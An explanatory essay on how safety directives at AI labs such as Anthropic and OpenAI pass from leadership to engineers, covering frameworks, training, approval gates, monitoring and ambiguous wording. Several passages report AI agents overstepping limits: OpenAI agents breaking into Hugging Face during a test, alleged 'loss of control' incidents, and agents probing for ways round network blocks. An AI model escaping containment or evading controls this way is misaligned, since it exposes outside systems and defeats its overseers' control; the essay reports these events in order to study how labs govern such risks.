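# How safety policies set by AI lab leadership reach technical staff, and how labs check that they are understood

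## What written safety rules does an AI lab have, and who must act on them?

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their leaders write rules meant to keep the models from causing serious harm, such as which tests come before a release, who may copy a model's files, and when a training run has to stop. A written rule of this kind is a safety directive.

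The people who sign a directive rarely carry it out themselves. Technical staff do that work, meaning the researchers and engineers who build, train, test and run the models. Some are contractors rather than employees of the lab, often working through a staffing or data firm. So a lab can have a sound written rule that its technical staff don't follow, and its leadership may be slow to find out.

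### Safety frameworks

A lab's most visible safety rules are in its safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not yet published anything, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Zhipu (now called Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no framework in July 2026, according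 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine companies.

The three labs at the top of that report card all have a written safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework.

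In most frameworks, the lab names a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability), runs evaluations (tests) to see whether a model has reached it, and promises stronger protections if it has. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model at its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model at "Critical", it requires safeguards during development. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

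Staff also have to keep up with revisions. METR has indexed nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework for staff to follow, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation. The new document covers how OpenAI's practices line up with new laws in California and the European Union. It warns that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so an engineer who asks whether something counts as a catastrophic risk could get two different answers, each correct under its own framework. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

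These documents began as voluntary promises, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how they became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which adds that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The duty falls on the company, but compliance depends on what individual staff do in their work.

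### One directive, four layers

A hypothetical lab might have a directive that tests of dangerous cyber skills run without internet access, so that a model that may be good at breaking into computers can't reach any real ones during the test. Real labs have similar rules. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI would no longer let its frontier models reach the internet during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containing models during research in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments.

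On its way from the leadership to a machine, the invented directive exists in four forms.

| Layer | Text at the invented lab |
|---|---|
| Public framework | "Tests of dangerous cyber skills run without internet access." |
| Internal standard | "Any evaluation that asks a model to find or exploit a software flaw runs on a network with no route to outside machines. The head of security approves exceptions in writing." |
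| Working rule | "Launch cyber evaluations with the profile *isolated*. If a software package is missing, install it from the internal mirror." |
| Setting in code | Block all outgoing connections, except to the mirror. |

The public framework adds commitment, because outsiders can read the sentence and hold the lab to it, but it lacks detail. It leaves open which skills are dangerous and whether a model counts as offline if it can reach other machines inside the company. Real frameworks have the same gap. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a risk threshold, or which protections the model will then need. That seems fair for a document about models that do not exist yet, but it leaves many decisions to people further down in the lab.

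An internal standard settles the details by defining loose phrases and making someone responsible for exceptions. OpenAI has at least two documents at roughly this level, an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. It describes the definitions in the AI safety plan as "optimized for operational decision-making", which suits an internal standard. But a definition can be too narrow. The invented standard covers any "evaluation", so it would not apply if a team used the same hacking exercises to train a model, although the leadership would surely have wanted it to.

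The working rule is the version that staff use day to day. It might be a runbook (step-by-step operating instructions), as in the table, or a guideline for people who label data. It lets someone in a hurry follow the directive, but it tends to leave out the reason. An engineer who has only seen the runbook knows which profile to pick but may not know what it protects against. The mirror, a server that keeps copies of public software, was also added at this layer, by someone whose tests kept failing because a package was missing. The mirror needs its own internet connection to fetch those copies, so the "isolated" network is now connected to a server that is online, although no one decided to weaken the directive.

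A setting in code is also a working rule, and it applies at any hour, even to a newcomer who never opened the runbook. But it covers only the cases someone wrote into it. If a researcher launches a cyber test under a different profile, the block does nothing. And if nobody records the reason for the setting, an engineer tidying up old configuration two years later may well delete it.

### The people who act on it

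At the invented lab, at least five groups have a part in keeping those tests offline.

- Researchers design the tests and launch them. They also decide whether a new test is a cyber test at all, often without noticing that they have decided anything.
- Infrastructure engineers build the isolated network and look after the mirror. For them the directive is mostly a question about routes and permissions.
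- On-call staff, the engineers who take turns answering alarms, tend to meet the rule when it is in the way: a long test has crashed overnight because it could not reach something.
- Data workers write exercises for the models or label records of what the models did. One of them might be the first to see a sign that a model got out, and whether anyone else hears of it depends on the labelling guideline.
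- Outside testing firms are separate companies that build or run evaluations for a lab. If a firm uses its own servers, the lab's setting in code does not exist there, and the firm has only the written text to go on.

Outside firms also work within labs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors with access to OpenAI's internal models and systems. METR also documents safety frameworks. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers put controls on both employees and contractors, including the chief executive.

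### Four different questions

The question "Do the staff know the safety rules?" combines four questions: did the rule reach the people who needed it, did they understand it, did they follow it, and was it adequate, meaning good enough to control the risk?

One of these steps can happen without the one before it, as the invented directive shows.

Suppose the directive to run tests offline never reaches an outside testing firm. The firm's tests still comply because its servers have always been offline, even though nobody there has heard of the rule. The tests stop complying when the firm moves to rented cloud machines.

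Or suppose a researcher has read the rule and mistakenly thinks its purpose is to stop models from looking up answers. She still follows it, because she keeps her tests offline. But when she writes a test whose answers aren't on the internet, she sees no reason for the restriction and asks in good faith for an exception.

An on-call engineer, by contrast, can recite the directive and explain why it exists, yet still break it at two in the morning by opening a connection for ten minutes because the results are due at nine. Repeating the rule to him would not help, because he already understands it.

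Finally, a model could break into the mirror and reach the internet from there even though everyone has the rule, understands it and follows it exactly. That would be a fault in the rule, since the staff did nothing wrong.

An inspector who checked only the network logs for rule violations would catch the on-call engineer but might well miss the rest. For the same reason, a lab can pass a compliance review, which assesses whether it did what its policy says, even if its rules would fail an adequacy review.

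It can be hard for outsiders to separate whether a lab followed a rule from what the rule means. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "high" in cybersecurity risk. Outside experts claimed that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently for long periods, which in its view the model had not shown. Nobody can determine whether OpenAI complied until someone settles what the clause means. If safety specialists can read a published clause in two ways, the engineers who have to apply it presumably can too.

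### What the public evidence can bear

Nobody outside a lab can observe how a directive spreads within it. The public has several kinds of indirect evidence, which differ a lot in the conclusions they can support.

Company policies show what a company has promised, but they are weak evidence of what its staff do. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to actions as serious as pausing development. The scores record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The researchers also acknowledge that documents may not reflect practice, so a lab's score may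 not match how carefully it works.

Incident reports are probably the best evidence of how a rule fails, because each one describes what people and machines actually did in one case. But they cover only failures that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. The company that had the failure also often writes the report.

Press accounts reveal things that companies would rather not publish, but they are hard to verify. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied it, and the outlet put the denial at the top of the article. Readers outside the company have little evidence for deciding which version is right. Claims made in lawsuits are also hard to verify. ITPro reports that California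 has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth before safety. These are one party's allegations, and would be much stronger evidence if a court tested them.

Surveys are scarcer. In the main one, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices, and five answered. Such answers can show that a company claims to have a reporting channel or a safety team, but not whether its engineers know about the channel. The institute also compared public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' conduct, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

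Researchers in fields such as medicine and aviation have directly measured whether people understand and follow written instructions, but the public record on AI labs contains no such measurements. How far the results from other fields apply to AI labs is debatable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in other industries, as an ideal to build towards. It doubts that such arguments can easily become as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. This is a serious objection when judging whether a rule is adequate, since that depends on what the model can do. It matters less when judging whether staff received and understood the rule, because a tired engineer with a runbook is not so different from a tired nurse with a drug protocol.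 However, hospitals probably revise drug protocols less often than Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, when it issued five versions between February and July.

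## How do the rules get from leadership to the people doing the work?

Each of those five versions had to reach people who were busy with something else. A lab can announce a change to the whole company, train people, appoint someone to answer questions, circulate its risk assessments, leave managers to explain things to their teams, or build the rule into its software. Most labs probably use a mixture. The methods aren't interchangeable, because people learn very different things from an announcement than from a software block.

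The published frameworks describe only some of these channels. A lab may, for example, brief its staff every week without publicly committing to do so.

### Announcements

A company-wide email or a talk by the chief executive works well for telling staff that a directive exists and that leadership cares about it. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes strong executive backing as essential for this, because so much else competes for people's attention. At the time, the company sent all employees its evaluation reports and quarterly updates on its progress towards future protections. It also asked them how the policy could improve, and found their suggestions "immensely helpful".

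Announcements tend to leave out what a change means for a particular reader's work. Suppose the invented lab emails everyone that tests of dangerous cyber skills will run offline from Monday. Someone who works on image generation can ignore the email, but an infrastructure engineer now has a week of extra work. A researcher whose coding test happens to include finding bugs may not realise that the email applies to her, and someone who joins the lab on Tuesday never receives it.

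A changelog lasts longer than an email, and a good one includes the reasons for changes. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six. According to the changelog, the shorter interval had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their methods. An evaluator who reads this can tell that the extra time is probably meant for improving methods.

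Companies differ in how quickly they publish changes to their safety policies. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to its Frontier Governance Framework to publish what changed and why. Both commitments concern public notice, and staff may hear much earlier, but an engineer who relied on OpenAI's public page could work from an old version for a month.

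### Training

Onboarding reaches the newcomers who missed the announcement, and a trainer has time for examples and questions. But the material has to be general, since nobody knows what a new hire will be working on in a year. It also goes out of date. Someone who joined Anthropic in January 2026 and studied version 2.2 of the policy would have seen the company rewrite it the following month.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to screening its employees and contractors and training them regularly. This commitment appears under insider threats, meaning people who misuse their access or let someone else use it, so the training probably covers security more than the tests a model has to pass. The framework doesn't provide for teaching staff the framework itself, and none of the eight governance commitments in Anthropic's policy mentions training. Either company might still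 train its people thoroughly.

Even if a lab trains everyone, its completion records show only that people finished the course. To find out whether the course had any effect, an employer has to look at what people do afterwards. Security departments do this for phishing, where an attacker imitates a trusted sender to steal a password. They send staff fake phishing emails and compare how often trained and untrained people click.

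An AI lab could run a similar comparison on its own directives by randomly choosing which teams take the course on cyber tests first, then counting how many tests each group launches under the wrong network profile. No lab appears to have published anything like this. Without such a comparison, mandatory training is decent evidence that a rule reached people but weak evidence that they will follow it.

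Labs can also run drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find their weaknesses), which it considers more durable. That seems right for testing a filter, but red-teaming a filter won't show whether the engineer on call knows what to do when an alarm goes off.

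This matters more now than it did in 2025, because OpenAI has since given people a demanding role in its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. People who have practised are probably better at deciding, in half an hour and on inconclusive evidence, to stop an expensive training run.

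### Someone to ask

No course can cover every case, so staff need someone to ask. At Anthropic that is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the officer is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer's other duties include proposing updates, approving decisions about developing and deploying models, checking major contracts against the policy and making sure the work has enough resources.

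An officer is valuable when a rule is vague. If two teams at the invented lab disagree about whether a bug-finding exercise counts as a cyber test, an officer can settle it in an afternoon and explain the reasoning. Without an officer, each team would probably choose the interpretation that suits it.

But by default the answer reaches only the person who asked. Another team with the same problem will either ask again or guess. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the officer to record interpretations where other staff can find them, although the officer may well do so. People also have to notice that they have a question, and a researcher who never wonders whether her test is a cyber test won't ask.

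Sometimes an interpretation does make it into the text. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing much of the work. A harder case came up in discussion, in which AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, and put its answer and reasoning in the July changelog. It had already revised the threshold in April, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anyone who reads the changelog now has the same answer as the people in the discussion. A question about one team's test setup is unlikely to be written up this way.

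Having one person both approve decisions and interpret the rules for making them keeps the answers consistent. But it is a little awkward, because an engineer who thinks the officer has misread a clause needs someone else to go to. Anthropic provides for this by letting staff send noncompliance reports to another executive.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership. If it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, the group decides. OpenAI appoints members for renewable one-year terms and expects the chair to rotate. This brings in fresh judgement, but a departing chair may take with them the memory of how the group settled earlier cases. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, which should help if the next chair reads the records.

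### Who gets to read the risk report

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which covers how dangerous its models are, what protections it has in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. A document like this can give staff the reasons behind working rules, which are usually missing from the rules themselves. For example, an engineer who has read how a thief could misuse a stolen model needs little persuading that models should be hard to copy.

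The report also creates obligations, because Anthropic commits to keep its practices in line with the protections that a report describes, or else to track and report noteworthy deviations. Describing how a team works is therefore close to promising that it will keep working that way. A team that hasn't read the passage about itself could break that promise by reorganising its tools.

Version 3.4 changed who sees the full text of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Previously, Anthropic had to share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff, presumably everyone with the ordinary level of access. Now it must share them with at least 200 employees, and regular-clearance staff get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic's reason is that some information may be important to the risk assessment but sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization, especially in light of the company's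 ongoing growth".

I find it hard to fault the aim. 

An unredacted report might well describe the company's weak points. When Anthropic assessed in 2024 how someone might steal a model, it assumed that the biggest risk was an insider's compromised device, and each additional reader of a sensitive document puts it on another laptop.

How much harm the change does depends on which passages are removed and who needed them. Most engineers can launch a test on an isolated network without knowing which attack got through the old one, so they probably lose little. Someone who maintains a protection loses more if they can't read the paragraph on how it fails. The policy sets a minimum number of readers but doesn't specify which jobs they should hold. That number is also fixed, while the company is growing. Two hundred people would be a fifth of a company of 1,000, but 4% of a company of 5,000.

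Anthropic promises to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version, but makes no such promise about the version for staff, so an engineer might not know that anything is missing. In an external review under the policy, Anthropic may redact only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, so an outside reviewer could read things about Anthropic's safeguards that most of its engineers can't.

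With fewer readers, there are also fewer people who can spot a mistake. Anthropic relies on employees to do this, and notes that those with the full text can raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers are probably enough, as long as some of them work on the relevant systems. The restriction seems reasonable on balance, but it would be better if the policy guaranteed that the people who run a protection can read the parts of the report about it.

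It isn't clear that staff as a whole get less information than they did in 2024, when they received evaluation reports and quarterly updates. Under version 3.4, regular-clearance staff get the lightly redacted Risk Reports about as often, and all full-time employees (so not contractors) get the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains the company's goals for improving its protections. The policy doesn't mention quarterly updates to all employees. Anthropic may have dropped them or may still send them, since the 2024 account described a current practice without committing the company to continue it.

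OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Because employees have to ask for the summary, this does little for those who don't know there is anything to request.

### Down through the managers

Engineers probably learn much of what they know about a directive from their manager, who can explain what it means for their team in a way that no company-wide text can. For example, a manager can tell the team that its nightly tests are moving to the isolated network, and who will help if they break. Some directives can require a lot of this work. In 2024, Anthropic expected that its next level of security would mean "changing every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows", and its security team spent significant time with researchers and other teams working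 out how to do this without making them less productive.

The trouble with relying on managers is that every retelling can lose something. Suppose a directive passes from the leadership to a department head, then to a manager, a team lead and finally an engineer. That makes four hand-offs. If each person passes on 90% of what they received, the engineer gets

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66% of the original. For 90% to survive all four hand-offs, each person would have to pass on about 97.4%.

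The 90% figure is made up, and the calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that every hand-off loses the same share, that nobody restores what an earlier person dropped, and that the engineer has no other source.

The average also understates the problem when every part of a directive matters. Suppose a directive has ten points, and each has a 90% chance of surviving each of four hand-offs, independently of the others. The engineer will receive six or seven points on average, but the chance of receiving all ten is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%.

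Engineers miss far fewer points when they have a second source. If half of them also read the original directive in full, an engineer misses a given point only if the relay lost it (34%) and she didn't read the directive (50%). That happens about 17% of the time, so the point gets through in about 83% of cases. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because careful managers and careful readers are likely to be on the same teams.

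Real managers don't drop information at random, either. They leave out what seems irrelevant, and they are often right to. If the missing third was about contracts with cloud providers, the engineer is better off without it. It is more worrying when they leave out the reason for a rule or its exceptions, which are easy to cut when someone has two minutes at the end of a meeting. A manager can also add something, such as a hint that nobody will mind if the rule waits until after the release. The percentage of information passed on doesn't measure such additions, which may do more damage than the omissions.

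### Gates and defaults

A gate is an approval or technical check required before work can proceed. Unlike the other channels, it works even on people who have never read the rule.

Multi-party authorisation, which requires more than one person to approve an action, is a good example. If an engineer at the invented lab wants to copy a model's weights, the files that contain what the model has learned, to another machine, she submits a request stating her purpose. The storage system checks that her role allows such requests and forwards hers to a second person. Until that person approves, the copy command fails. Once they do, she has access to the files for two hours, and a log records both names. This system enforces the lab's directive that nobody may copy a model alone, even if she has never heard of it.

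Anthropic was introducing controls of this type in 2024, with temporary access and the fewest possible permissions. It reported that staff received them well because peer review was already normal across its engineering, research, communications and finance teams. This is the company's own account, but people plausibly mind a control less when it resembles something they already do.

OpenAI has similar controls. It lists multi-party approval among its protections for unreleased weights, and under its Preparedness Framework it also wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of companies, two reported that they gave staff access to "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, only temporarily and for a legitimate research need. But one company reported having no formal risk management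 requirements for deploying a model internally.

A gate can put a new rule into effect quickly, as happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly soon, then reviewed computing jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting to move to environments that met the new security requirements. Researchers with jobs on hold could tell from the delay that the rules had changed, even without a memo. OpenAI says the response involved "great cost and delays to frontier research".

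OpenAI has added more safety requirements since then. In September, it argued that labs should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it was still writing a framework for this. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI researchers had to link every research job involving AI agents to an approved safety case. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

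A gate can't convey the reason for the rule. The engineer who wants to copy the weights learns that she needs a second person, but not that the lab is worried about a thief with one stolen password. If she finds the same files on an older system without a gate, nothing she has learned would stop her from copying them. If she regards the gate as mere bureaucracy, she may even look for such a system. A short explanation in the refusal message, with the name of someone to ask, would take almost no effort to add and might help with both problems.

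Software can require a second person to approve each request, but it can't ensure that they think about it or know what to look for. An approver who gets forty requests a day and doesn't know what a bad one looks like will approve all of them. A gate greatly reduces the number of people who have to understand a directive, but those few have to understand it well. A lab that wants to know whether its gate works should probably start by checking the approvers' understanding.

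A gate also covers only the cases someone foresaw. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. This was a sensible use of limited resources, but it depended on guessing correctly where the danger was. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. It estimates that the monitoring takes additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored runs use.

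A default is a setting that applies until someone changes it, which makes it weaker than a gate. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI restricts outgoing connections by default when it runs models. This protects against forgetfulness, which may be the most common reason people break rules. It offers less protection against someone who faces a deadline and has permission to change the setting. The framework doesn't specify who has that permission.

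AI agents now do some of the technical work, and they also need to follow the lab's rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies want their models to behave. Training is supposed to instil this behaviour, but CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI's admission that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version of the Model Spec. Both documents deal with general conduct. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers how to give a coding agent a working rule, such as which network profile to use for a cyber test. A network block applies to agents as much as to people, but an agent may be far more persistent in looking for a way around it. For this reason, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research environment.

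## Why do engineers read the same rule differently?

Software can enforce a rule on people who have never read it, but many of a lab's rules depend on people reading them. Two careful engineers can read the same sentence, both mean to follow it, and do different things. Sometimes one has made a mistake. In other cases the sentence leaves something unspecified, and each engineer fills it in differently without noticing.

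### Where the readings part

Suppose the invented lab tells its teams to rerun the safety tests after any significant change to a model. One engineer takes "significant" to mean the weights have changed. Another thinks giving the model a web browser counts too, since the model can now do things it couldn't during the last tests. The directive doesn't define the word, so neither is clearly wrong.

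A rule can be ambiguous even when it gives a number, as Anthropic's old three-month interval between evaluations was. When Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, it found that the latest round had finished three days late and that the policy didn't clearly define the interval. The interval could, for example, run from the end of one round to the start of the next, or from end to end. If a round takes two weeks, those readings put the deadline two weeks apart.

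Engineers can also read a rule differently when its purpose isn't stated. Say a runbook at the invented lab requires engineers to keep test logs for 90 days, and storage is running short. An engineer who assumes the logs are for debugging keeps the error messages and deletes the bulky records of network traffic. If the lab wanted the logs to trace a break-in, the engineer has deleted the records it needed.

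A rule can also have unclear scope. "Never copy model weights off the secure cluster" plainly covers the finished model, but it's less clear whether it covers a half-trained version saved overnight or a small model trained to imitate the large one. Anthropic had a similar question about its own policy, which named placeholder tasks for testing how well a model works on its own. Its evaluators replaced them with tasks they considered better, but the policy could be read as either allowing this or requiring an amendment first. Anthropic stood by the new tests and rewrote the passage.

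Finally, a rule can conflict with another instruction, most often a deadline. Suppose a directive requires a person to review the transcripts that the monitoring software flags, and the results are due on Friday under the release plan. By Wednesday the software has flagged 4,000 transcripts, which would take about 133 hours to read at two minutes each. The engineer reads 200, finds nothing and reports the review as done. She might defend this by saying that people normally review a large set by sampling it, which is true in many settings, but she probably wouldn't have interpreted "review" that way if she'd had another month.

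Anthropic's three-day delay in testing looks like a milder conflict of this kind. The teams had to test both on time and well, and they used the delay to get better at drawing out what the model could do. Data workers have the same problems with labelling guidelines.

### Why the author doesn't notice

The author of a rule is badly placed to find its gaps because they already know what it is supposed to mean. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) reports five experiments on conveying emotion and tone in writing, in which participants tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail. The paper attributes this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective when judging someone else's. Writers "hear" their intended tone while typing, even though readers see only the words.

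*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (Petrasch and Jucks, 2026) describes how one of the five experiments tested this explanation. Participants wrote an e-mail and then read it aloud. Those who read it in the tone they had intended overestimated how well readers would understand it, as usual, but the overconfidence disappeared among those who had to read it in the opposite tone. Hearing their words in the wrong tone apparently showed them how a stranger might read the text.

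The evidence on speech is more mixed. In one experiment that Petrasch and Jucks review, speakers recorded an ambiguous phrase with one of four meanings in mind, and listeners tried to pick the right one. Both groups overestimated how well the listeners would do, even when speakers and listeners had no language in common. In another experiment, participants who knew the intended meaning but only listened while someone else spoke did not overestimate what others would understand. So knowing the meaning can't fully explain the overestimation, and producing the sentence oneself seems to matter. If that holds for directives, a colleague who sat in the same meeting but didn't write the text may judge its clarity better than its writer.

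Petrasch and Jucks ran an experiment with 327 students in German-speaking countries. In one scenario, a chatbot tells a student that the cafeteria will be open for another half hour. She finds the doors locked and replies, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no way of knowing that the doors were locked, but participants still tended to expect it to detect the sarcasm and answer accordingly. An engineer who gives an AI agent a task may likewise assume that it knows things she never told it.

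Students judging sarcasm are a rough substitute for engineers reading a network rule. A technical instruction depends little on tone, and engineers share a vocabulary and can ask what a rule means. These experiments make it plausible that people who write directives overestimate how clear they are, but they don't show by how much.

### A test with soldiers

An experiment in the US Army comes closer to the situation in a lab. Commanders attach a statement of intent to their orders, explaining the operation's purpose so that subordinates can adapt when the plan fails. An article published in 2000 described how well this worked in four active-duty battalions.

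The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to turn it into orders for their companies. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to their battalion commander.

The investigators then introduced two unexpected reports from the imaginary battlefield. In one, something had blocked a company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger goal. In the other, the company had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The investigators asked the battalion commanders what they expected each company commander to do, then gave the company commanders the same reports and had the battalion commanders judge their answers.

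Four company commanders in each of four battalions responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of these (53%) as matching their intent. But three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the situation. In another three, the company commander chose something substantially different, and the battalion commander accepted it because the reasoning was broadly right. That leaves 11 real matches, or 34% of all decisions.

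Someone who cares only about what the companies would have done could count the lucky matches and get 14 out of 32, or 44%. For judging whether understanding got through, 11 out of 32, or 34%, is the fairer count. The sample is small either way. The 95% confidence interval around 34% runs from roughly 20% to 52%, and it should be wider because the 32 decisions came from only 16 people.

Company commanders who had worked for their superior for as long as 21 months showed no clear advantage over those who had done so for only a week. The commanders who matched their superior's intent had gone back to the written intent and the procedures, and knew they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally didn't refer to the statement of intent, and some stuck to their assigned task even when nearby events endangered the larger goal. In some cases, a company commander and a battalion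 commander disagreed about what a standard military term such as "delay" meant.

These results show that people can leave a briefing in apparent agreement and still make different decisions when something unexpected happens. The three decisions that commanders let pass also suggest that a leader may not notice the difference. The one-third figure can't be carried over to engineers, however. The investigators deliberately chose situations that the orders hadn't foreseen, whereas most days at a lab are ordinary, and an engineer who is unsure can usually message somebody before acting. On the other hand, the officers had common training, a written statement of purpose, a week to prepare and a meeting in which to explain their plans, and few engineers get all that for a new network rule.

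### What does "double" mean?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research led to disagreement over one phrase. The February 2026 version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities as a whole were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic meant the first.

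The current policy explains the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers train with three times as much computing power as the year before, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Anthropic multiplies the two into an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. Progress of this kind compounds, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting those two years into one, which takes an effective scaleup of about 81× in a year. (Anyone who simply doubled the 9 would get 18×, and would be badly wrong.)

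An engineer might think that the threshold concerns productivity. If an internal study found that researchers get twice as much done with AI tools, she would conclude that the company had crossed it. But even if doubled productivity produced two years of algorithmic progress in one, algorithms would improve by 9× that year instead of 3×. The supply of computing power would still grow by 3×, because faster research wouldn't lead to more chip factories that year. The total would be 27×, a third of what the threshold requires.

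Even that is probably too generous, since researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. If doubled productivity made algorithms improve only 40% faster, the total would be about 14×.

| Case | Computing power | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective scaleup in a year | Rate of progress against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's example baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve 40% faster | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
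| Productivity doubles, algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Doubled rate of progress | any mix | any mix | 81× | 2 |

The two middle rows are illustrations and don't come from Anthropic. The last column converts compounding growth into a speed by dividing the logarithm of the scaleup by the logarithm of 9. If computing power kept growing at 3× a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year to reach the threshold, a gain that would normally take three years.

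Under the current policy, a model past the threshold counts as "highly capable". If a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic has to complete an external review. An engineer who wrongly believed that a model had passed the threshold could file a noncompliance report in good faith, thinking that Anthropic had skipped a required review. Placing the threshold too high would be a worse mistake, because staff might not report a problem when they should.

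In April, Anthropic replaced the phrase with a clearer definition. On its website, the company credited readers with noticing the ambiguity and said the edit didn't significantly change the substance. The policy's changelog gave largely the same account, but added that "further discussion" of the threshold had led to "some substantive changes". A reader of both could reasonably wonder whether the rule had changed or only its wording.

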